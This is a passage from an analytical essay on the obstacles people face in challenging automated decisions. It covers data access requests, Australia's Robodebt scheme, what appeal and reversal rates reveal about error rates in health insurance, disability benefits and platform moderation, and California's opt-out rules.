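These figures do not show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and Stewart accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects selection. Stewart also coded the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which made strong cases more likely to end up in the group with evidence. A better argument for access is that the borrower cannot find a mistake in a calculation without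 knowing what went into it.

Stewart proposes giving people a test version of the system. After a refusal, the borrower would have 30 days to request access. She could then enter up to 50 variations of her data and see how the score changed. If removing the repaid loan turned the refusal into an approval, she would have grounds for an appeal and the lender would have to justify its decision. She would not see the model itself, so the lender could protect its trade secrets. This would give her much better evidence, but it would also add a step to a procedure that many people already abandon.

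### Sending, waiting and getting an answer

Sending a simple request is usually quick. In the 2025 study by van Kempen and colleagues, the researcher, who had a prepared email and a lot of practice, took 79 seconds on average to find a broker's procedure and submit a request. Phone calls took more than four and a half minutes, and the staff who answered were often unaware of the law. Some forms did not work. One asked for a grocery-store loyalty card number but accepted only email addresses. In the 2026 study, two computer-science students spent about 45 hours on 680 requests. The borrower has to write to only one lender, but she also has to make a case in her request, which takes much longer than 79 seconds.

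Getting an answer is much less certain. Besides the Californian work, *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) reports an early European test with 341 organisations, most of them popular websites. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed 121 access requests connected with the group's own cases since 2018.

| Study | Requests | Result | Speed |
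|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* | Access, 341 organisations | No data obtainable from 36% | 16.4 days on average |
| van Kempen and colleagues, 2025 | Access, 454 brokers | No answer from 43% | Half of the answers within 6 days |
| van Kempen and colleagues, 2026 | Deletion, 322 brokers | No answer from 70% | Half of the answers within 3 days |
| van Kempen and colleagues, 2026 | Opt-out, 358 brokers | No confirmation from 14% | Half of the answers within 1 working day |
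| noyb | Access, 121 requests | No answer to almost 30%, incomplete answer to 53.7% | Not reported |

The 70 percent figure may overstate the problem. Some brokers may have recognised that the names were invented, and others probably regarded the page confirming receipt of a form as their answer. The noyb requests come from disputes the group chose to pursue, many of them with very large technology companies, so they are not typical.

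Regulators' assessments are more positive. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection authorities, reported that about two-thirds of the authorities in a joint exercise rated compliance with the right of access between "average" and "high". These ratings may overstate compliance because they cover 1,185 organisations that answered a questionnaire, and a company that ignores requests from the public may also ignore a regulator's questionnaire.

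Even a quick answer may not contain what the person needs. Karnam and colleagues found that TikTok supplied people's data at once, and Instagram and YouTube often within 15 minutes, but none of the three companies disclosed in these files why it had collected the data, how long it would keep them or who else received them. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) found that none of the major online services they examined met every legal requirement. Of the 195 brokers that never answered in the 2025 study of brokers, 69 had acknowledged the request. A borrower who receives such an acknowledgement can't tell whether anyone is working on her case.

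Her refusal stands in the meantime, and disputes can take far longer than the 16 days of the European test. In a case that noyb brought against YouTube, a user waited more than five years for data. The group's lawyer pointed out that such a delay prevents people from using the other rights that depend on the answer.

### How the losses multiply

None of these studies followed people from an automated refusal to a completed review. An invented example can show what happens when moderate losses follow one another. Take 1,000 people whom a lender's software has wrongly refused:

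| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the right | 60% | 600 |
| Find the route | 70% | 420 |
| Pass the identity check | 80% | 336 |
| Assemble and send the case | 50% | 168 |
| Are still waiting when the answer comes | 90% | 151 |
| Have the error corrected | 50% | 76 |

No stage stops more than half of the people who reach it, but the lender puts right only about 76 of its 1,000 mistakes.

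Because the shares multiply, improving one stage raises the total in proportion. If the lender fetched the records itself, and 75 percent of people completed their case instead of 50 percent, it would correct 113 errors. If everyone waited for the answer, the total would rise to only 84. If everyone who passed the identity check sent a complete case, the lender would correct at most 151 errors. The gains might be smaller in practice, because people who now learn of the right without help are probably more persistent than those who would learn of it from a clearer notice.

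Removing the need to request a review has a much larger effect. If a person reviewed every refusal and still corrected half of the errors, 500 of the 1,000 people would get the right decision. The reviewer might miss more errors because they would not have the documents that a determined borrower sends. But they would have to correct only about 8 percent of the errors to do better than the request procedure.

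The lender would also have to review all the correct refusals. Suppose again that a review costs €50 and catches half of the wrong refusals, and that a correction is worth €400 to the borrower. The lender would spend €1,000 for each error it corrected if one refusal in ten were wrong, and €200 if half were. Reviewing every refusal would be worth the cost once about a quarter were wrong. Below that, the lender could automatically review only the refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those with scores just under the cut-off or a disputed debt on file.

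### Robodebt

Australia's government, by contrast, gave people more to do. Australian law bases social security payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, so recipients have to report their income. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared these reports with the figures that employers gave the tax office, and staff had examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide details.

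The scheme later known as Robodebt shifted most of this work to recipients. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The government planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three years the scheme covered, and its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The overview of a later Royal Commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the procedure. The department told recipients to go online and explain the difference between the two sets of figures. If they did not, its system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt, to which it could add a 10 percent penalty.

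This averaging produced false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost the job and claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The system could then treat the benefits as an overpayment, although the person earned nothing while receiving them.

To disprove a debt, people had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Robert Cummings, who had to track down years of payslips, told the broadcaster SBS, "I was basically having to prove my innocence." Some former employers had closed or would not help, and some people were embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefits. The department could have used its legal powers to get the information from employers, as it had before.

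The department also made it difficult to reach a person. Its employees left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. They did not test the screens with users before the launch, and the website sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Many letters went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed their correct yearly income without warning that the system would use their answer to calculate a debt.

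Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect to raise most debts against people who had not responded. A politician's account of Senate evidence in the Tasmanian Times gives figures for July to December 2016. The department sent 217,403 letters, and 36,305 of them led to no debt. It raised 133,282 debts and reduced or waived 12,733 of them, just under 10 percent. These figures do not show how many people contested a debt and failed.

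They were also a poor guide to how many debts were wrong. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Some people went as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, but their wins did little for anyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these decisions and carried on averaging. The cases would have become public if the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it did not.

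In the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and found that officials had used dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found it unreasonable to make people prove old earnings when they had never had reason to expect such a demand. Robodebt would have been unlawful even with better letters and a working website. But because its debts, like the borrower's refusal, took effect if the person did nothing, every obstacle to responding helped the organisation.

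### Whether AI assistants remove the burden

An AI assistant can explain a refusal, look for the right form and draft a request in minutes. Sun and colleagues built one called Privy, which reads a website's privacy policy and highlights where the user should click next. An evaluator who followed its instructions on 14 websites completed 52 of 54 tasks, in 3.2 steps on average. All 15 participants in the user study completed at least one task with its help.

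This is good evidence that AI can help people find the route and send a simple request. However, the evaluator counted a task as successful if it ended at the right point on the website, which does not show that the company complied. Four participants doubted that companies would comply.

Help with drafting is also less useful if the borrower has no evidence. An assistant can write a clear statement that she has repaid a loan, but the lender may still want the bank statement, and neither she nor the assistant can see how the repayment would affect her score. Some of the people Jo and colleagues interviewed would have checked a chatbot's answers on an official website or by phoning the benefits office, where they would again have to wait on hold. Five of the ten accepted its answers without checking, and could have missed a deadline or sent the wrong document if those answers were wrong.

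If requests become easier to make, organisations will probably receive more of them. Data brokers in California's registry reported 99 million opt-out requests, 58 million deletion requests and only 4 million access requests in 2024, according to the 2026 study by van Kempen and colleagues. Several companies already send opt-out and deletion requests on behalf of paying customers, though it is unclear from these figures how many of the requests came from such services. Human review also takes a person's time, whereas a broker can process an opt-out with software.

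If a lender's reviewers can handle 200 requests a month and 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after six months a new request has to wait three months. In the example of 1,000 wrongly refused people, suppose AI help raises the share who find the route from 70 to 90 percent and the share who complete their case from 50 to 80 percent. If nothing else changed, the number of cases sent would rise from 168 to 346, and the lender would correct 156 errors instead of 76. But if the longer queue meant that only 60 percent of people were still waiting when their turn came, and hurried reviewers corrected 35 percent of errors instead of 50 percent, the lender would correct 73. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues measured queues, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely.

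Organisations may also use software to answer the extra requests. In the 2025 broker study, most brokers that responded acknowledged the request within one working day, typically by automatic email. Seven rejected it almost instantly because they could not verify the researcher's identity, without asking for more information.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more optimistic about government. He argues that agencies could use AI to process large numbers of claims while courts and the public use it to examine those decisions. Software that sorted requests and collected the records for a reviewer could shorten the queue. But if it also decided the outcome, the borrower would complete all eight steps and receive another automated decision instead of a human review.

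California has tried to make requests easier to send without an assistant. In January 2026 it opened a website where residents can send a single deletion and opt-out request to every registered data broker instead of filling in hundreds of separate forms. Brokers had to start processing these requests on 1 August, and in mid-November it was still too early to know how well they were complying. A similar website for human review could send the lender the refusal and proof of identity in a standard form, and require the lender to attach its own records. The borrower would then have less to write and gather, and the reviewer could spend more of the time on the decision.

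## What low numbers of appeals do and do not show

Organisations sometimes defend their decisions by pointing out how few people appeal. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did so when it faced criticism over Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability. According to The Canary's *One DWP benefits decision is overturned every minute of the working day* (2021), the department said people had appealed against 9 percent of its 4.4 million initial decisions since 2013, and tribunals had overturned 5 percent. A spokesperson said it got decisions right "for the majority of PIP claims".

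A lender could argue that if only 20 of 1,000 refused borrowers ask for a review, its software was probably right about the other 980. Critics often argue the opposite, that if most appeals succeed, most refusals must be wrong. Both arguments draw conclusions about people who did not appeal from how many others did, or from how often those appeals succeeded.

### From few appeals to few errors

The lender's argument depends on four assumptions: people know they can ask for a review, asking takes little money, time or effort, those who receive a wrong decision can tell it is wrong, and those who can tell do ask. Wrong decisions can go unchallenged if any of these is false.

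Many people do not know their rights, even in a field as familiar as health insurance. Americans whose insurer refuses to pay and then rejects their appeal may be able to take the case to an independent reviewer. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 KFF survey in which 40 percent of consumers believed they had this right, 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought they did not. More people may know that they can complain to the insurer itself.

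Asking for a review often takes a lot of time and effort. In interviews for DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), one claimant described waiting about an hour and 45 minutes on the phone to reach an adviser, and another had gone into work while ill to print the form. Both challenged their decisions, so their accounts show how much time and effort a challenge can take, but not how many people this deters.

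Whether people can recognise a wrong decision depends on what they are told about it. A PIP decision letter lists the points awarded for each activity, such as preparing food, and claimants can compare these with their own experience. The borrower is given only a sentence about lending criteria. Even with the list of points, interviewees who had thought they were ineligible before they applied generally did not challenge the result, though some may have been entitled to more.

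Finally, people who are unhappy with a decision often do not appeal. In KFF's survey, only one in ten insured adults with insurance problems had filed a formal appeal. Some of those problems would not have justified an appeal, but that is unlikely to be true of nine in ten.

A low number of appeals does not prove that decisions are accurate. Robodebt is an extreme example, because the Australian government reduced or waived few of the debts even though the scheme was unlawful. A low number of requests for review would be better evidence of accuracy if refusals gave clear reasons and people could ask for a review with one click.

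### Why people let a decision stand

What a low number of appeals shows depends on why people did not appeal. A person's failure to appeal is some evidence that the decision was right if she understood the decision and accepted it, but not if she never learned that she could challenge it.

The PIP interviews are useful because 20 of the 37 people interviewed had not challenged their decisions. They had not asked for a mandatory reconsideration, in which the department looks at the decision again. Claimants must ask for one before they can appeal to an independent tribunal.

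Some people had not realised that they could challenge the decision. One said, "I don't remember seeing anything written on the letter saying you could challenge." The decision letter does explain how to dispute a decision, so an organisation may provide this information without most people taking it in.

Others expected to lose. That was reasonable for the reconsideration, where the department changes only about one in six initial decisions, but claimants win about two-thirds of the cases that tribunals hear. Someone who judged her chances by reconsideration alone could give up a good claim, just as the borrower might if she wrongly put her chance of success at one in ten.

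Effort and distress put off other people. Some were exhausted after applying, and one person who had received no points expected a challenge to be harder than the application: "If you challenge something, it's a fight." A policy officer at the MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, told The Independent that people also hold back "for fear of losing what little support they already have". This fear applies to people who received part of what they asked for, and would not affect a borrower who was refused outright.

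Finally, some people accepted the decision. Many who had received an award were content with it and thought the scoring was fair. Others saw no need to dispute the outcome but did not say they were satisfied.

Accepting the decision is the only reason for not appealing that supports the department's inference, and only if the person was able to judge the decision. The interviews cannot show how common each reason is, because the researchers chose a small sample to cover different kinds of claimant. According to The Canary, mental distress reportedly stops four in ten PIP claimants from appealing. If that is even roughly right, the low number of appeals reflects the difficulty of the procedure as well as the quality of the decisions.

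### From many reversals to many errors

The reversal rate is the share of completed reviews that change the original decision. It is a poor estimate of the error rate among all refusals because people choose whether to appeal, and those with good cases may be more likely to do so.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 40 of the people wrongly refused and 10 of those correctly refused appeal, and the reviewers judge every case correctly, 40 of the 50 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 80 percent, although only 5 percent of all the refusals were wrong.

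Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that 50 people appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. On average, 40 of them will succeed. The organisation would publish the same figures as before, 50 appeals and an 80 percent reversal rate, although 16 times as many of its decisions were wrong.

An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence. If the borrower sends a payslip that the lender had not seen, and a reviewer then approves the loan, the software may have been right on the information it had. Whether its refusal was an error depends on what one wants to measure. The scoring model was not at fault, but the lender still refused someone who qualified, and perhaps its form should have asked for the payslip.

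### How wide the uncertainty is

Simple arithmetic shows how much these figures leave open. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal against, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed and *e* the error rate among all refusals. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. The appeals then reveal wrong decisions amounting to *a* × *r* of all refusals. Nobody has checked the remaining share, 1 − *a*, which could contain no errors or consist entirely of errors. So

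*a* × *r* ≤ *e* ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

If people appeal against 10 percent of refusals and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the error rate among all refusals is at least 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8) and at most 98 percent, because the 90 percent that nobody appealed could all be correct or all be wrong. The gap between the two limits always equals the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits equally, so only appeals against a larger share of refusals can narrow the gap. Even if people appealed against half of all refusals, the gap would still be 50 percentage points.

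The upper limit is lower if we also assume that refusals people appeal against are at least as likely to be wrong as those they don't. The overall error rate then cannot exceed the reversal rate, and the range becomes 8 to 80 percent. The assumption is often plausible, because people usually have some idea of whether they have a case. But obstacles can deter people with good cases, as the closure of US Social Security offices did.

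The assumption that reviewers are always right is doubtful too. A reviewer who routinely confirms what the software decided will miss errors, and the true minimum will be higher than *a* × *r*. Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions, as when a shop that rightly refused a €20 refund pays it anyway because arguing would cost more.

### Health insurance

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of these refusals, and insurers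 fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions they reconsidered.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The error rate could be from 9 to 98 percent, depending on how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document.

Differences between insurers are hard to interpret for the same reason. People appealed 1.6 percent of refusals by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, which reversed 51 percent of the refusals appealed. CVS Health had the highest share of refusals appealed, at 19.9 percent, and Centene had the highest reversal rate, at 95.5 percent. Kaiser might make fewer mistakes, or its members might find it harder to appeal, and these two rates are not enough to tell which.

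Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In 2022, people appealed against 19.6 percent of refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed against only 1.5 percent of refusals but won 63.9 percent of those appeals. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment, or perhaps equipment refusals were more often wrong.

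Newer figures are less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the percentages that large insurers had to publish for 2025. The insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private companies and 43 percent in marketplace plans, which people buy through exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act. The newer Medicare Advantage figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the fall from 80.7 to 67 percent does not show that decisions improved.

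Insurers also do not have to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages. An insurer that reversed one of two refusals and one that reversed 5,000 of 10,000 could both report 50 percent. Without *a*, the reversal rate sets no useful limit on the error rate. A rule the US government proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts.

The appeals procedure may explain part of the difference between programmes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two programmes. KFF cites a government inspector's office, which suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals more carefully. If so, a higher reversal rate may reflect better review rather than worse initial decisions.

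Marketplace insurers also report on claims for payment after treatment. In 2024 they refused about 85 million such claims from providers in their networks. Patients appealed against at least 262,982 of these refusals, about 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld 66 percent of those they reconsidered. The error rate across all the refusals could be anywhere from 0.1 to 99.8 percent, because these figures don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

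Many of these refusals probably did not need an appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 percent concerned medical necessity. A doctor's office may also send a corrected claim and be paid, while the original still counts as refused. The low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence either that patients are suffering or that insurers are accurate.

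None of these figures separates automated from human decisions. Insurers use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks such technology partly explains why they answer half of ordinary requests within about a day. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of such technology. Without that information, the rates show only how often people appeal against insurers, and it is unclear whether they would differ for refusals made by software alone.

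### Online platforms

The use of automation is much clearer on social media. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people complain to a platform, free of charge, about its decision to remove a post or suspend an account. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a European Parliament parliamentary question, notes that the platform may not decide such complaints by automated means alone.

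The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions in this way and platforms had reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that these services reversed 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

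Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". The differences between companies are a reason to be cautious about reading it that way. YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of its decisions and the online shop SHEIN 93.5 percent. SHEIN might carelessly remove legitimate products, or its sellers might often get products restored by supplying a missing document. YouTube might make better decisions, review complaints less generously or receive more hopeless ones. It reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". This is consistent with YouTube receiving many hopeless complaints, but the suspensions could also discourage good ones.

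Neither the Commission nor Maynard compares the number of complaints with the number of decisions that people could have complained about, so readers cannot work out a range for the error rate from their figures. But readers can still use the figures to check a company's claims. TikTok acted without human review on 93.8 percent of the content it found in breach of its rules, and later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of these automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. After complaints, TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions it reconsidered.

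Both figures can be right only if people complain about roughly 5 percent of decisions or fewer. If TikTok makes 1,000 decisions and 24 are wrong, 52 complaints that include all 24 errors would produce a reversal rate of 46 percent. If people complained about 10 percent of decisions and won 46 percent of the time, at least 4.6 percent of decisions would have to be wrong for all the reversals to be correct. Either the checks missed errors, reviewers reversed correct decisions, or many complaints concerned decisions that the checks did not cover.

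Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports its mistaken removals as a share of all content, which makes its error rate look very small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced in a quarter. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that less than 1 percent of content was removed for breaking its rules. If the true figures were close to these limits, about one removal in ten would have been a mistake. Someone whose post was removed would want to know the error rate among removals, because the billions of posts that Meta left alone have no bearing on her case.

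### When the platform does not turn up

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform.

This looks like strong evidence that platforms wrongly reject complaints, though Maynard suggests that either stronger cases survive to this stage or the platforms are too lenient with themselves. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) points to a further explanation, which is that the centre rules for the user by default when a platform does not supply the disputed content. The centre, one of the independent bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and 7,378 of them (72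 percent) were default rulings of this kind.

Users won about 88 percent of cases if default rulings are counted. They won 59 percent of the cases in which the centre could examine the content. For suspended accounts, they won 35 percent of the cases it could examine, but there were fewer than 150 of these because platforms hardly ever sent the material. Maynard's 85.5 percent probably includes many default rulings as well. The European Commission reports a lower figure for the first half of 2025, 52 percent of closed cases.

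A default ruling shows that the platform did not cooperate, but it does not show whether the original decision was wrong. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not send user data without an agreement that protected privacy. Users who won by default often got little from it because the rulings are not binding, and the centre receives frustrated messages from these users every week.

### Disability benefits in Britain

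PIP is useful because two kinds of reviewer can consider the same case. A health professional assesses the claimant and recommends a score, and a case manager at the department makes the original decision. Because people make these decisions, the figures cannot show how often software is wrong, but they do show how much a reversal rate depends on the reviewer.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked the department to reconsider 20 percent of them. The department changed the award in 16 percent of the reconsiderations it completed, and about a third of these cases then led to an appeal. In 19 percent of those appeals, the department changed its decision before a hearing. Tribunals overturned the decision in 65 percent of the cases they heard.

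The tribunal reversed decisions that the department had already confirmed, so the two cannot both have been right about all these cases. The people who went on to the tribunal probably had better cases than those who stopped, which explains part of the difference between 16 and 65 percent. But the decisions would look much more reliable from the first-stage results alone than from the tribunal's.

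The department's own effort also affects how often reconsideration changes an award. In 2019 it began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence where that seemed useful. The share of all PIP reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. The original decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse within a year.

New documents explain few of the reversals at tribunals. *Personal Independence Payment* (Davies, 2024), a parliamentary answer on behalf of the department, gives the main reason recorded in each case. In the first nine months of 2023, new documents accounted for 1 percent of overturned decisions and convincing spoken evidence for 37 percent. In another 56 percent, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. The share for documents had been 15 percent in 2016. Documents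 may have played a smaller part in other cases, since only the main reason is recorded. Documents would probably matter more to the borrower, because she will not have a hearing at which to explain herself.

The department still reports that tribunals overturned 3 percent of initial decisions. This is accurate, but including changes made during reconsideration and just before hearings raises the share to about 7 percent. Both figures are shares of all decisions, including the 54 percent that awarded PIP. Some of those claimants wanted a higher award, but others had nothing to dispute. If every change had concerned a refusal, the department and tribunals would have changed about 16 percent of refusals. Accessable's *One in seven rejected PIP claims is overturned, DWP figures show* made the same point about earlier figures, when 14 percent of rejected claims were overturned but ministers usually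 quoted the share of all decisions, which was 4 or 5 percent.

The ranges for these programmes are all too wide to settle an argument about accuracy:

| Decisions | Share challenged | Share of reviews that changed the decision | Possible error rate | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% | Some, extent unknown |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% | Unknown |
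| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% | Unknown |
| PIP, all initial decisions, 2021 to 2025 | 20% | 16% at reconsideration, 65% at tribunal hearings | 7% to 87% | A person decides |

### What the two rates can establish together

Multiplying the share of decisions that people appeal by the share of appeals that succeed gives a minimum error rate, which can disprove a claim about accuracy. Suppose a lender states that 99 percent of its refusals are correct, but borrowers challenge 5 percent of them and win 40 percent of those challenges. At least 2 percent of the refusals were then wrong. To defend its figure, the lender would have to argue that its reviewers had reversed correct decisions or that the borrowers had supplied new information.

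Changes over time can also suggest whether people who did not appeal had weaker cases. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that led to an appeal rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, while every year insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the decisions they reconsidered. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the reversal rate should have fallen. For example, if 40 percent of the additional appeals and 81 percent of the others had succeeded, the rate would have fallen to about 67 percent.

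So patients probably could have overturned many of the refusals they did not challenge in 2019. The food-assistance experiment in Pennsylvania led to a similar conclusion, but the evidence on insurance refusals is weaker, because enrolment grew from 22 million in 2019 to 33 million in 2024 and insurers may have been refusing different treatments by then.

The missing fact is the error rate among refusals that nobody appealed against. If *u* stands for that rate, and reviewers are right, the overall error rate is

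*e* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Based on the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024, if 5 percent of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 14 percent, and appeals would have corrected about two-thirds of the errors. If 40 percent were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 45 percent, and appeals would have corrected only about a fifth of the errors. An insurer could find out which assumption is closer to the truth by having competent reviewers re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

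## Opting out before the decision is made

The people in those appeal figures already had a decision. The borrower would opt out earlier, while applying for her car loan, perhaps by ticking a box marked "have a person assess my application", without knowing whether the software would have approved her.

This changes the calculation. A refused borrower weighs the cost of a review against her chance of success, but someone deciding whether to opt out has to ask how much better her chances are with a human. Let *m* be the chance that the software approves her, *h* the chance that a person does, *B* the value of approval and *C* the extra cost of the human route, delay included. If only the outcome matters to her, she should opt out when

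(*h* − *m*) × *B* > *C*.

With the earlier figures of €400 and €65, a review was worth requesting if it had at least a 16 percent chance of success. Opting out is worthwhile only if a person is at least 16 percentage points more likely than the software to approve the applicant. If she thinks a person has a 70 percent chance of approving her and the software 60 percent, opting out is worth €40 to her, which is less than the €65 cost, so she stays with the software. Few applicants have grounds to expect a larger gap, so the same small cost will probably deter more people from opting out than from requesting a review.

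Some people opt out for reasons other than improving their odds. A traveller who dislikes face scans opts out to avoid the scan, even though they will almost certainly reach the gate either way. This motive adds a fixed amount to the left side of the rule, as the value of a hearing did for reviews.

### What makes an alternative usable

An opt-out is of little use if it leads to a bad procedure. A usable alternative is a human route that ordinary people can find and complete without much more delay, cost or risk than the automated one. A two-day human decision is fine if the software takes one day, but it may be useless if the software takes two minutes and the seller won't hold the car.

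| Basis of comparison | What to ask | A human route that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How much later does the answer come? | Six weeks, against six minutes online |
| Money | Does it cost more, directly or through worse terms? | Only online applicants get the lower interest rate |
| Place | Can she use it from the same place, with the same equipment? | A weekday appointment at a branch 60 kilometres away |
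| Chance of success | Would the same person do about as well? | Staff can't see the records the software uses, and refuse when in doubt |
| Treatment by staff | Do staff treat the request as normal? | Staff ask what she is trying to hide |

A good result in one row doesn't make up for a failure in another. For example, a free and friendly interview doesn't help a wheelchair user who can't get into the building.

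The chance of success is the hardest to compare. If the software approves 60 percent of applicants and staff approve 40 percent, the staff may be stricter, or the people who opt out may have messier credit histories. The lender could find out by having staff assess a random sample of the applications that went to the software.

Opting out of an automated online identity check can require adequate equipment. In February 2022 the US tax authority began to let people who did not want a face scan prove their identity in a live video interview. This helps people who object to facial recognition, but someone who can't complete the scan because she has an old phone and a poor connection will struggle with a video call too.

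### California's opt-out rules

California has some of the most detailed rules on opting out. The state's privacy regulator requires businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions to offer an opt-out by 1 January 2027, unless an exception applies (CPPA, 2026).

The rules cover less than CPPA first proposed. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency limited ADMT to technology used without human involvement, mainly to make the rules simpler for businesses to follow. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. The list still includes decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that a business is covered only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28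 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. According to an earlier CPPA fact sheet, the underlying privacy law generally does not apply to government agencies or non-profits, so the rules would not cover a government scheme like Robodebt in California.

The rules cover lending, but they may do little for borrowers. The privacy law exempts data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial-privacy statute, and that includes much of what a lender collects from a loan applicant. The rules are more likely to help a renter whose landlord uses screening software.

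The landlord's company must show the renter a prominent notice before or when it collects her data. The notice must explain in plain language what the software will decide, how it uses her data, how she can opt out and what will happen to her application if she does. The company must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one of them must be a form linked from the notice, and a cookie banner does not count. The company may not make her open an account or formally verify her identity to opt out. If she opts out before the company starts running the software on her data, it may not start. If it has already started, it must stop within 15 business days. The company must also give her a way to confirm that it has acted on her request, and wait 12 months before asking her to change her mind.

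The CPPA also regulates how businesses design the request process. The path to the option that protects privacy must not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to the less protective one. A business may be in breach if it knows that a link is broken or an inbox goes unread and does nothing about it. A page can count as a dark pattern even if nobody intended it to mislead, which is close to Sunstein's view that sludge need not be deliberate.

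These rules regulate the opt-out request strictly but leave the procedure that follows nearly unregulated. The CPPA sets no deadline for the human decision and doesn't require it to be as cheap or as accurate as the automated one. The agency's examples are about clicks, buttons and forms, so a company with a one-click opt-out and a six-week queue would probably comply, though one could argue that the wait makes the protective path "longer". The ban on retaliation could help a renter if the company slowed her application because she had opted out. But a regulator would have to show that this was the reason, whereas it can act against a misleading page without proving intent.

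### Offering an appeal instead

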